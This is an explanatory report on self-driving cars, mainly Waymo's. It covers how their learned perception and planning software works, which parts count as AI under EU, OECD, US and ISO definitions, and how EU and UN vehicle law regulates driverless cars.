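# Self-driving cars as AI systems: learned perception and planning, legal classification and safety assurance

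## What a self-driving car's computer does

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that a computer drives for a whole trip, with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, sells taxi rides in such cars in more than a dozen American cities.

Programmers wrote part of the software in self-driving cars line by line. Engineers trained the rest by running large mathematical models on examples, many of them recordings from the road, and adjusting the models until their outputs were close to the right ones. This mixture raises three questions. Which parts of the car count as artificial intelligence, given that legal and technical definitions differ? How do those parts work? How can anyone know that the car is safe if nobody can read the rules it drives by?

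### The driving task and the six levels

"Self-driving" is a loose term. Engineers have a stricter vocabulary from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard that the engineering society SAE International wrote with the International Organization for Standardization. The standard lists both "self-driving" and "autonomous" as deprecated terms.

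The driving task is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. It covers steering, speeding up and slowing down, detecting and classifying what is on the road, responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. It does not include choosing a destination or departure time, so a taxi passenger who types in an address is not driving, even if the car has no human driver.

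The levels of automation follow from who does which part.

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over after a failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
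| 3 | Conditional automation | System | System | A person who must be ready | Limited |
| 4 | High automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The most important distinction for safety is between level 2 and level 4. A level 2 car can hold its lane and keep its distance, but a person has to watch the road constantly and step in at once when something goes wrong. That person is the driver, even when not paying attention. At level 4, the people in the car are passengers. If a computer fails, or the weather becomes worse than the system can handle, the system has to bring the car to a stable stop, for instance on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on. SAE International calls such a stop a minimal risk condition. At level 3, the system does all the driving but may prompt a person to take over, and then keeps driving for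 at least several seconds while that person gets ready.

The levels describe how driving is divided between the person and the system, not how well the system drives. The manufacturer fixes this division when it designs the feature. A level 2 system that drove for a month without a mistake would still be level 2, because it is designed for a person to catch its mistakes. For the same reason, nobody can work out a car's level by watching it drive. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation because it acts only for a moment, and neither does conventional cruise control, which holds a speed without responding to traffic.

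Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, an essay on the company's engineering choices, describes trying to reach level 4 by improving a level 2 product until it no longer needs the driver as "a false summit". It argues that human supervisors handle odd situations without noticing, so those situations are never identified as problems to solve. Waymo has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning holds as far as it goes, because a supervised mile is evidence about a person and a machine together, and separating the machine's share takes further work.

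### The system and the conditions it can handle

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that can together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. It includes the sensors and onboard computers, so it is much more than an AI model. The term applies only to level 3 and above. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, describe Waymo's ADS, the "Waymo Driver", as a level 4 system that operates without a human driver either in the vehicle or at a remote desk.

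Some self-driving cars do get help from people working remotely, and the standard distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a person gives the ADS information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage. In one of the standard's examples, a car stops in front of an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises the object as an empty bag and tells the ADS to proceed. The ADS then does the driving. If the remote person steered or braked, that would be remote driving, which counts as human driving rather than automation.

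Every level 4 system has an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to work, which can include places, road types, speeds, weather and times of day. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that runs only on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. A taxi service needs a much larger domain, which its operator usually extends in stages. In July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon take the human specialists out of its cars in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, at first with only employees as riders. In Dallas, where the public could already hail a car on ordinary streets, the company ran a separate round of driverless testing for freeways.

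An operator can also restrict where its cars drive. Waymo had opened freeways to its cars in five of its operating areas, but in November it stopped all freeway driving in the United States after a ban in California, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The cars kept driving on other streets. A claim that a driverless car is safe always applies to a particular set of conditions, which can change within a week.

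### The size of Waymo's service

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported on 30 November that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, the latest count of the fleet, because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Six weeks earlier, DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, had put the fleet at about 4,000 and the company's target at 20,000 by the end of 2027.

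Counts of the places differ slightly. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reported 15 American cities at the end of October, with 15 more to come. Aguilar Prieto reported 13 operating areas in mid-November, and Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, had reported 13 metropolitan areas in September. The lower November count probably doesn't reflect any closures, since one operating area can include several cities, as the San Francisco Bay Area does.

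The firmest figure for distance comes from Waymo itself, which counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Those five areas account for the whole total, so it seems to exclude miles from newer cities such as Houston. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reports that the total had passed 300 million by late October. This is plausible, because in June *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reported a pace of more than 4 million miles a week, which would have brought the total to 300 million in August.

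Hubbard (2026) analysed state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* and found 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week. Nearly half the miles were driven without a passenger. The mileage matters here mainly because it is the denominator of every crash rate Waymo publishes.

### A pedestrian steps off the kerb

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 25 miles an hour along a street with parked cars on both sides, and a woman ahead steps off the kerb. Waymo's *Behind the Innovation*, the company's 2024 account of its software, gives the usual order of work as sense, perceive, predict and plan, and control comes last.

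1. Sensing: cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser light) deliver raw signals, which at this point are only brightnesses, distances and speeds.
2. Perception: software turns the signals into a description of the scene, in which there is now a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, at the right edge of the lane, moving left at walking pace.
3. Prediction: software estimates where she may be over the next few seconds, with a probability for each possibility, since she might carry on across, stop or jump back.
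4. Planning: the planner chooses a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each position, and in this case the trajectory slows the car and stops it short of her.
5. Control: software converts the trajectory into braking force and steering angle, and corrects both as the car drifts from the plan.

At 25 miles an hour, a car covers about eleven metres every second, so the computer has to repeat the sequence many times before the woman reaches the middle of the road. If she looks up and steps back, the computer's next description of the scene will change, and so will its prediction and plan.

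The five names refer to jobs, and a developer does not have to write a separate program for each. According to Waymo, the early industry built many small specialised modules, such as ones for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and recognising green lights. The company found this approach unmaintainable at scale and moved to fewer, larger models. The extreme case is a pure end-to-end model, a single network that takes in camera pixels and puts out steering commands. Waymo does not go that far, and runs a separate onboard check on each trajectory before the car drives it.

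### Written code and trained networks

The learned parts of the car are neural networks, which are long calculations done in layers. The input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a camera image. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer outputs a few numbers, such as the probability that the image contains a pedestrian. Engineers design the structure of this calculation but do not choose the weights, which can number in the billions in a large network.

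Training sets a network's weights. A network that estimates whether a person at the kerb will enter the road within three seconds, for example, starts with random weights, so its first estimates are worthless. Engineers feed in a recorded scene in which the person did step out, and the network outputs 20 percent. A training program measures the gap between the estimate and what happened, calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would narrow the gap, and adjusts every weight a little in the better direction. Given the same scene again, the network might now output 21 percent. The program repeats this over millions of scenes. Engineers then test the network on scenes they held back from training, because it could do well on the training scenes just by memorising them.

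In this example, the recording already contains the right answer because it continues past the moment of the estimate. For other tasks, a person or another program has to label the data, for example by marking which part of an image is a cyclist. Waymo describes a continuing cycle in which automated tools identify driving that needs improvement, labelling software sorts the data, and engineers retrain the models and test them in simulation.

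Ordinary code can contain a rule such as "if the light ahead is red, stop before the line." A programmer can find that rule, a reviewer can check it, and a careful correction changes little else. A trained network's output for a woman with a pushchair, however, depends on all its weights together. No line of code specifies how it responds to pushchairs, so engineers have to test it on many of them to find out.

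Developers use trained networks because nobody has managed to write down, in terms of pixels, what a pedestrian looks like in rain, at dusk, half hidden behind a van. A network trained on enough examples can recognize the pedestrian in most such cases.

Engineers describe a network's errors statistically because it is right on most inputs but not all. They can usually trace a fault in written code to a line that gives the wrong result every time certain conditions occur. A network will also normally give the same output for exactly the same input, but no two inputs on the road are exactly alike, and nobody can list in advance the ones it will get wrong. Engineers can instead measure how often it fails on a large sample. Retraining it to fix one failure changes weights throughout the network, so they then have to measure the rest of its performance again. Even an error that occurs once in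 a million miles will happen about four times a week in a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week.

The measured rate also holds only for conditions like those in the sample. An error rate measured on sunny streets in Phoenix is not a reliable estimate of the rate in a Denver snowstorm. Engineers call a difference between the training data and real-world conditions a distribution shift, and they need separate data and tests for snowstorms.

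## Which parts of the car count as AI

Lawmakers and standards bodies differ on which parts of a self-driving car count as AI, and most do not draw the line between written code and trained networks.

### The main definitions

The most influential definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *What is AI?* explains that its members chose to define an "AI system" rather than AI itself because a system is a more tangible subject for policy. The current version, from 2023, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and can affect physical or virtual surroundings. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*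 (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and traced most official definitions back to the OECD.

The definition in the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, is nearly the same. Under Article 3(1), an AI system operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because adaptiveness is optional, a network in a car can still be an AI system if it stops learning before its developer installs it.

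The American federal definition of AI, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), dates from January 2021. It keeps the OECD's older wording, in which a system pursues "human-defined objectives". Under its second sentence, AI systems perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options for information or action, which is close to how a self-driving car works. A system can meet the definition without learning anything, because Congress defined machine learning separately, as one application of AI. The definition applies to a chapter of law about research programmes, so meeting it does not by itself bring a car under any safety rule.

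ISO/IEC 22989, an international vocabulary standard for AI, has an even looser definition. It requires only an "engineered system" that generates outputs such as forecasts or decisions for human-defined objectives, and it doesn't mention inference. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) object in *What's Really Different with AI?* that this definition includes any system that follows rules written by people. They object to the EU wording on similar grounds, because any sufficiently complex set of rules could be said to infer something.

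The narrowest of these definitions is the one written for road vehicles. It belongs to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which engineers usually call ISO/PAS 8800, and it has several layers:

- An AI model generates an inference or prediction "without being completely defined by human knowledge". A trained network is the usual example.
- An AI component is either an AI model or a piece of software that prepares the model's input or processes its output.
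- An AI system is an item or element that uses at least one AI model.
- "AI element" is a looser term. ISO gives both the trained model and the AI system as examples.

An AI component can therefore contain no AI. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that a hand-written program that prepares data for a network is part of the AI system, yet engineers still assess it under ISO 26262, the older safety standard for vehicle electronics. The vocabulary may change again, because in October 2026 ISO registered a project for a new standard on definitions and concepts, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*.

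### What falls outside the EU definition

Nearly all the software that drives a car is machine-based, acts with some independence and affects its surroundings, so whether it counts as AI under the AI Act depends mostly on whether it "infers". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interprets this word broadly. To "infer how to" generate outputs refers both to calculating an output from an input, which every program does, and to the way developers build the system, which must involve AI techniques. These techniques are either machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which software reasons from facts and rules that experts have encoded. Software that runs only on "rules defined solely by natural persons" falls outside the definition.

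The Commission gives four kinds of software that it would exclude:

- Basic data processing follows fixed instructions, with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Sorting a database is an example.
- Classical heuristics are experience-based methods for finding a good enough answer. The Commission's example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores each position with a written formula.
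- Simple prediction covers tasks that a basic statistical rule can do, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.
- Aids to mathematical optimisation include linear regression, and also machine-learning models that speed up an established calculation.

The European Commission approved a draft of this text on 6 February 2025 and adopted the final version on 29 July. It is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

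The chess example is hard to reconcile with the rest. Looking ahead through moves is a search method, and the Commission's own list of knowledge-based AI techniques includes "search and optimisation methods". The OECD essay treats Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as an AI system because its good moves came largely from reasoning about how the game might continue. Many hand-written driving planners work much the same way.

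The Commission uses the AI systems "deployed in self-driving cars" as an example of software that makes predictions in real time, in an environment with a practically infinite number of possible situations. This puts learned perception and prediction inside the definition of an AI system, but it does not bring in every program in the car.

### Nine parts of the car

The results below come from applying the EU definition and ISO/PAS 8800 to nine parts of a typical car. They are inferences from the wording, not official rulings.

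| Part | EU AI Act | ISO/PAS 8800 | Clear or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar firmware, which turns light echoes into distances | Outside, as basic data processing | Not an AI model | Clear |
| Kalman tracking filter, which smooths measured positions | Probably outside, as a long-established calculation | Not an AI model | Disputed |
| Neural object detector | Inside | AI model | Clear |
| High-definition map made with AI | Mapping software inside; the stored map is its output | The map is data; the mapping model may be outside the vehicle | Disputed |
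| Hand-written rule planner | Outside if it only follows rules; arguable if it searches | Not an AI model | Disputed |
| Learned planner | Inside | AI model | Clear |
| Validation layer | Depends on whether its checks are written or learned | Depends on the same thing | Disputed |
| Brake control | Outside, as a fixed formula | Not an AI model | Clear |
| Remote assistant | Outside, as a person | Not an AI model | Clear |

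Some parts of the car are clearly not AI, but only if their design is conventional. ISO mentions an engine control unit that uses AI to improve its performance, and ISO/PAS 8800 applies to it. The standard would also apply to a brake controller that contained a trained network. The remote assistant is a person, but having one does not take the rest of the system out of the EU definition of AI, which requires only partial independence from people.

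The everyday meaning of "infer" does little to settle whether a Kalman filter counts as AI. Suppose the filter is tracking a pedestrian. It predicts from her last known position and speed that she is now 2.0 metres from the kerb, but the lidar measures 2.4 metres. The filter takes a weighted average of the two, with a weight on the measurement of K = P / (P + R), where P and R are the variances (a measure of uncertainty) of the prediction and the measurement. If P is 0.01 and R is 0.03, K is 0.25, and the new estimate is 2.0 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 2.1 metres. In the everyday sense, the filter has inferred a position that no sensor reported. In a standard design, however, engineers write the motion formula and set the variances, so nothing comes from training. The Commission treats long and settled use of a method as a sign of basic data processing, and engineers have used Kalman filters since the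 1960s. The case against counting the filter as AI is firmer under ISO/PAS 8800, because human knowledge defines the whole calculation.

The map is hard to classify because a neural network may draw it before the drive or during it. If a company uses a network to draw lane lines from recorded sensor data and stores the result, the car later reads a file and does not run the network. An error the network made can still send the car into the wrong lane. If an onboard network draws the map while the car is driving, the map is simply the output of an AI model. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, for example, lists high-definition maps among the outputs of Waymo's driving model.

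The rule planner is the most contested part. A program made up only of instructions such as "if the light is red, stop" seems to fall under the EU exclusion for human-written rules. But the OECD essay uses almost the same rule for a driving system to illustrate how an AI system's objectives can be implicit. More elaborate hand-written planners generate hundreds of candidate trajectories, score each one with a formula for collision risk, delay and discomfort, and choose the best. The Commission's text could support classifying these planners either as optimisation methods, which are AI, or as classical heuristics, which are not.

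It is unclear whether Waymo's validation layer, the separate onboard check on each trajectory, counts as AI, because Waymo's essay does not specify whether the checks are written by hand or learned. The company's driving model does produce signals for validating trajectories, so at least some learned output seems to be involved. Any AI in the layer would still fall under ISO/PAS 8800, which applies to AI that serves as a safety mechanism as well as to AI that performs the main function.

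### Where the AI system begins and ends

Even after each part has been classified, "the AI system" could mean perception alone, the whole ADS, the car, or the taxi service with its maps, remote staff and software updates. All four contain components that infer outputs from inputs. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, used a broad definition that would have covered the car, since it included any software, hardware or tool that operates "in whole or in part using AI".

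What engineers have to test depends on which parts of the car count as the AI system. If perception is the AI system, they can run the detector on labelled images and count the pedestrians it finds. Suppose it finds 99 percent of them in any single image and processes ten images a second. If a woman's coat matches the wall behind her, the detector may miss her in five images in a row, and in that half second a car at 25 miles an hour travels more than five metres. Five straight misses would happen only once in ten billion attempts if each miss were independent, but these misses share a cause. Whether they matter depends on the tracker, the planner, the speed and the brakes, none of which the image test includes. Nolte and colleagues cite earlier work by Troubitsyna and others, who concluded that safety is a property of the system and that researchers urgently need to connect the performance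 scores of AI models to system safety.

Testing the whole ADS shows how the planner responds to a late detection. Testing the car also covers the brakes and tyres. Some failures appear only in the wider service, which includes remote assistance. If a remote assistant mistakes a concrete block for an empty bag and tells the car to proceed, the car may hit the block even if its perception software passed every test.

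Even the lower boundary of Waymo's system is hard to place. Waymo trains large "teacher" models, which are too big to run in a vehicle, and then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour. The simulator in which the driving model is trained and the "Critic" that grades its driving are also products of AI. An auditor who counts only the on-board software as the AI system would examine the student but not the teacher, although a flaw in the teacher can pass to the student. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves a similar gap. It covers interactions between the vehicle and external AI elements, but not the development of those elements, for which ISO offers the document only as a reference where no other guidance exists.

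The choice of unit also affects who is responsible for a failure. Under the AI Act's definition, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. Suppose a carmaker buys a perception network from a supplier, adds its own planner and sells the car under its own badge. The supplier may be the provider if the network is the AI system, but the carmaker is the provider if the whole ADS is. Waymo develops its own ADS and runs the taxi service, so these roles mostly fall to one company.

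In a Chinese criminal case that Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying language model because components they had built around the model had elicited the material. By the same reasoning, a carmaker that added a faulty instruction to a sound driving model would be responsible for the result.

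Providers of AI systems do not always have duties under the Act. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements, and the heavier obligations apply to a smaller class of "high-risk" systems.

### A driving model trained with Gemini

Chapter V of the AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which developers can adapt to many different tasks. These rules may be relevant to cars because the Waymo Foundation Model, the large model from which Waymo derives its driving software, includes a vision-language model that Waymo describes as "trained using Gemini", Google's family of general-purpose models. Waymo says it fine-tuned this network, which is trained on images and text, on its own driving data. The network helps the car interpret rare scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is physically clear, and the model's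 output can prompt the car to turn around or take another route.

That phrase could mean at least two things. Waymo may have continued training from Gemini's weights, which would make its model a modified Gemini, or it may have used Gemini to produce training material for a different network. Either way, Waymo has specialised the model for driving and made smaller versions to run in the car, and it is unclear whether the result is still general-purpose in the legal sense.

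The European Commission left the difference between AI systems and general-purpose models out of its guidelines. It comes closest to addressing it in its advice on AI agents, where it explains that an agent built on a general-purpose model is typically an AI system because it usually has an interface, which is a system component. If the same reasoning applies to self-driving cars, the ADS would be the AI system, the vision-language model would be one part of it, and any duties for Gemini itself would stay with Google. Sun and colleagues find that the boundary between models and systems is blurred, so it is uncertain which of the two a given modification changes. Waymo's taxis run in American cities, so the question has little practical effect until the company brings its system to the EU.

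### Grouping by function or by technique

Much of this difficulty would disappear if regulators classified systems only by what they do. SAE International's levels already work this way, and apply equally to learned and hand-coded planners. A category based on function covers every car that drives itself, and a developer cannot escape it by calling a planner a heuristic. It also matches the interests of the people at risk, whose injuries are the same whichever kind of software was driving.

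Nolte and colleagues make the engineering case with a hypothetical example. An automated car approaches a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The car dangerously keeps following the lane at a speed that leaves no time to stop, because its designers never specified that a pedestrian might be in a hidden area. Engineers can establish this before anyone has decided how to build the planner, and a hand-written planner with that gap would fail just as a learned one would. The technique matters only at the next step, when engineers who use trained networks for perception add a requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas.

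The paper's contributors include engineers from Mercedes-Benz, MAN and Infineon, which would benefit from fewer overlapping AI rules. However, a separate framework, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), supports the main point. It reports that its statistical methods apply largely regardless of the underlying technology, and it treats machine learning separately only where necessary, for instance to guard against overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples.

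One argument for a separate AI category is that a purely functional analysis could miss some failures. Skoglund and colleagues studied a network that estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. A wrong estimate can lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, to a runaway rise in temperature. Like an ordinary sensor, the network can give readings that are stuck or consistently too high, but it can also do so because of a distribution shift, which may be present from the start or develop after engineers collect the data. Engineers can't find such a fault by inspecting the network, because it is largely opaque. They need records of the training data, tests with deliberately disturbed inputs, and monitoring after the car is on the road. A rule that required only safe behaviour would give a regulator no specific reason to ask for these.

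Nolte and colleagues agree that a slight change in a network's input can greatly change its output, and that questions about labels and training data coverage are specific to AI. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as recommended in addition to the older standards whenever a safety-critical component contains an AI model.

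If training data and opacity are the reasons for having an AI category, the EU definition fits them badly. It includes expert systems that have no training data, and it may exclude some software that does. For example, the Commission's exclusion for aids to optimisation could cover a small network that generates starting trajectories for a conventional optimiser so that the optimiser finishes sooner. Yet that network learned from data and might generate poor trajectories in conditions the data didn't include, such as a snowstorm. The ISO/PAS 8800 test is whether human knowledge completely defines the model. This is closer to the source of risk, though Nolte and colleagues read the test as still including some expert systems.

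A vehicle's function should determine whether its developer must show that it is safe, and the presence of learned parts should then determine what extra evidence the developer must provide. ISO already divides the work roughly this way, with its vehicle-level standards covering hazard analysis and ISO/PAS 8800 covering the AI elements. But these two levels are hard to connect. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets, such as error rates, for each AI component. The framework finds that the existing standards do not make this possible for level 3 systems.

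## How European and international law treats AI in vehicles

Even when the EU's AI Act classifies a car's perception software as an AI system, most of its developer's duties come from vehicle law, which also determines whether anyone can sell the car.

### The two-step test for high-risk AI

Article 6(1) of the AI Act sets two conditions for AI in products. A system is high-risk only if it meets both.

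1. The AI system is a safety component of a product that falls under one of the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or is itself such a product.
2. That law requires an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale.

Annex I lists EU safety laws for products including toys, lifts, medical devices, aircraft and motor vehicles. A car meets the second condition because EU law requires type approval, in which a public authority certifies a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a "safety component".

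The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of changes to the AI Act dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, amended that definition. A component still qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The amendment clarifies that a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. The provider decides the intended purpose, for example in the instructions and sales material, but has much less control over the second criterion, which depends on what happens when the component goes wrong.

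The new Article 6(1a) excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. The exclusion for automation does not cover self-driving software, because Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

| Question | Perception system | Lane assistance | Music recommender |
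|---|---|---|---|
| Is its purpose to prevent harm? | Yes, it detects people so that the car can avoid them | Not necessarily; the maker may sell it as a comfort feature | No |
| Would its failure endanger anyone? | Yes | Yes, it could steer into another car | No |
| Is it a safety component? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the car need outside approval? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the first condition has already failed |
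| Is it high-risk? | Yes | Yes | No |

The lane-assistance example comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The same guidelines give a music recommender in a connected toy as an example of AI that is not a safety component. That reasoning also applies to a music recommender in a car, unless the car's design makes its failure dangerous. This could happen if the recommender shared a computer with the perception software and a software crash in the recommender could freeze both. The guidelines require a danger that is more than theoretical, so the carmaker would need to know how well it had separated the two programs.

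The guidelines are a consultation draft from May 2026 and quote the definition as it stood before July. Their explanation of "safety function" matches the one lawmakers later adopted almost word for word, so the conclusion about lane assistance will probably still hold.

### Why the high-risk duties do not bind carmakers directly

For most products, a high-risk classification brings duties under Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. The developer has to manage risks, use training and test data that meet quality criteria, keep technical documentation and logs, and give users adequate information. The system must also allow human oversight and be suitably accurate, robust and secure.

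The Act treats cars differently because they fall under Section B of Annex I, along with other motor vehicles, trains, ships and aircraft. Section A includes toys, lifts and medical devices, and developers of high-risk AI for those products must meet the Act's duties directly. For high-risk AI in Section B products, the amended Article 2(2) excludes nearly all of the Act, including Articles 8 to 15. Only Article 6(1), which classifies the AI as high-risk, Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 still apply.

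The new Article 60a allows EU countries to permit real-world testing of high-risk AI in Section B products, provided that they first adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission. Most of the articles from 102 onwards amend other laws, through which the high-risk duties can still apply to cars indirectly. Article 107 amends Regulation 2018/858, the main EU law on vehicle approval, and Article 109 amends Regulation 2019/2144, on general vehicle safety. When the Commission writes detailed rules about AI safety components under either regulation, it must take the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 into account, and carmakers must follow the resulting rules.

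"Take into account" is a weak instruction. According to the Omnibus recitals, the Section B laws will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". Lawmakers were stricter about machinery, which the Omnibus moved from Section A to Section B. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules. These requirements must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028.

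The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for AI in Annex I products to 2 August 2028. A car's perception system will formally become high-risk on that day, but its maker will have no AI Act assessment to complete. Any new duty will come from vehicle rules and apply from the date they set. ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, gives "vehicle safety components" as an example of the AI that will face high-risk obligations from August 2028, which is right about the classification but misleading about the obligations.

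Some of the least dangerous AI in a car is subject to more of the Act than the software that detects pedestrians, because Article 2(2) removes most of the Act's provisions only for high-risk systems. A voice assistant that controls only the music is not high-risk, so its provider must still make sure that users know they are dealing with AI.

### What EU vehicle law requires of a driverless car

The main EU rules for driverless cars are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. The Commission adopted them under Article 11(2) of Regulation 2019/2144, a power that the AI Act now ties to its own requirements. The rules apply to vehicles that drive themselves within a predefined area, on a fixed route between two hubs, or while parking. A taxi service like Waymo's would fit the first category.

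The regulation's basic requirement is that the system must be free of unreasonable risk, meaning that the overall risk to occupants and other road users must not be higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A footnote gives an indicative limit of 10<sup>-7</sup> deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, though a manufacturer can justify a different measure. At an average of 25 miles an hour, ten million hours is 250 million miles, nearly as far as Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026. No manufacturer could therefore show from road mileage alone that a new system meets the limit before it goes on sale.

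The regulation therefore adds requirements for particular situations. Some are precise enough to apply to the woman who stepped off the kerb in the earlier example. When someone moves into the car's path, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

T = v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the closing speed, β is the maximum braking, ρ is the delay before braking starts and τ is the time braking takes to reach full strength. The first term comes from the stopping distance, v²/(2β), which a car travelling at speed v would cover in v/(2β) seconds. For a car whose passengers wear seat belts, the regulation sets β at 6 metres per second squared, ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. At 40 km/h, or about 25 miles an hour, v is 11.1 metres per second and T is 1.18 seconds. The woman is 20 metres ahead, which is 1.8 seconds away, so the car has to miss her.

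This rule applies only if she was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before entering the lane. If parked cars hid her, the car need only reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. Neither requirement depends on whether engineers wrote the planner by hand or trained it.

A manufacturer also has to pass an audit of its safety management system, the set of company processes for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting the ADS. The certificate lasts for at most three years. The approval authority reads the manufacturer's hazard analysis and safety argument, makes spot checks, and tests the car on a track and in real traffic. Simulation can add to the prescribed physical tests but cannot replace them. After approval, the manufacturer remains responsible for the system's safety and must collect data on safety incidents and report them.

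The regulation contains few provisions specific to AI. A manufacturer that uses "continuous learning algorithms" must document how they process data. Such algorithms keep learning while in use, whereas developers normally train a driving network, test it and install a fixed version. The regulation sets no quality criteria for training data, although gaps in that data are one of the main reasons a trained network can become dangerous.

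Approval also limits how many vehicles can be registered. The Commission had planned to write rules for unlimited production by July 2024, but most driverless vehicles still depend on a small-series scheme that allows 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year across the EU. At that rate, Waymo would need about three years to register its current American fleet of 4,488 cars if they were all of one type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared for lifting the limit, but only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The parking system must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its path, without the exceptions that apply at higher speeds.

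The Commission adopted this amendment in March, before most of the AI Act began to apply, and its recitals do not mention the Act. The amendment therefore does not show how the high-risk requirements will be taken into account in practice. EU approval also does not entitle a company to run a taxi service, since each country still regulates how driverless vehicles operate on its roads.

### The UN rules

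Many countries base their vehicle rules on texts from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva. The forum approved two texts on automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries in a 1958 agreement, which include EU members, Japan and South Korea. Countries that apply it must recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer would not have to repeat the whole approval process in each one. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether to turn it into law.

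In early December 2026, Regulation No. 185 had the forum's approval but no legal force, although headlines such as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) could leave the impression that it already applied. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the 1958 agreement of the draft on 30 July, giving them six months to object. If more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation fails. Otherwise it becomes law when that period ends, around 30 January 2027.

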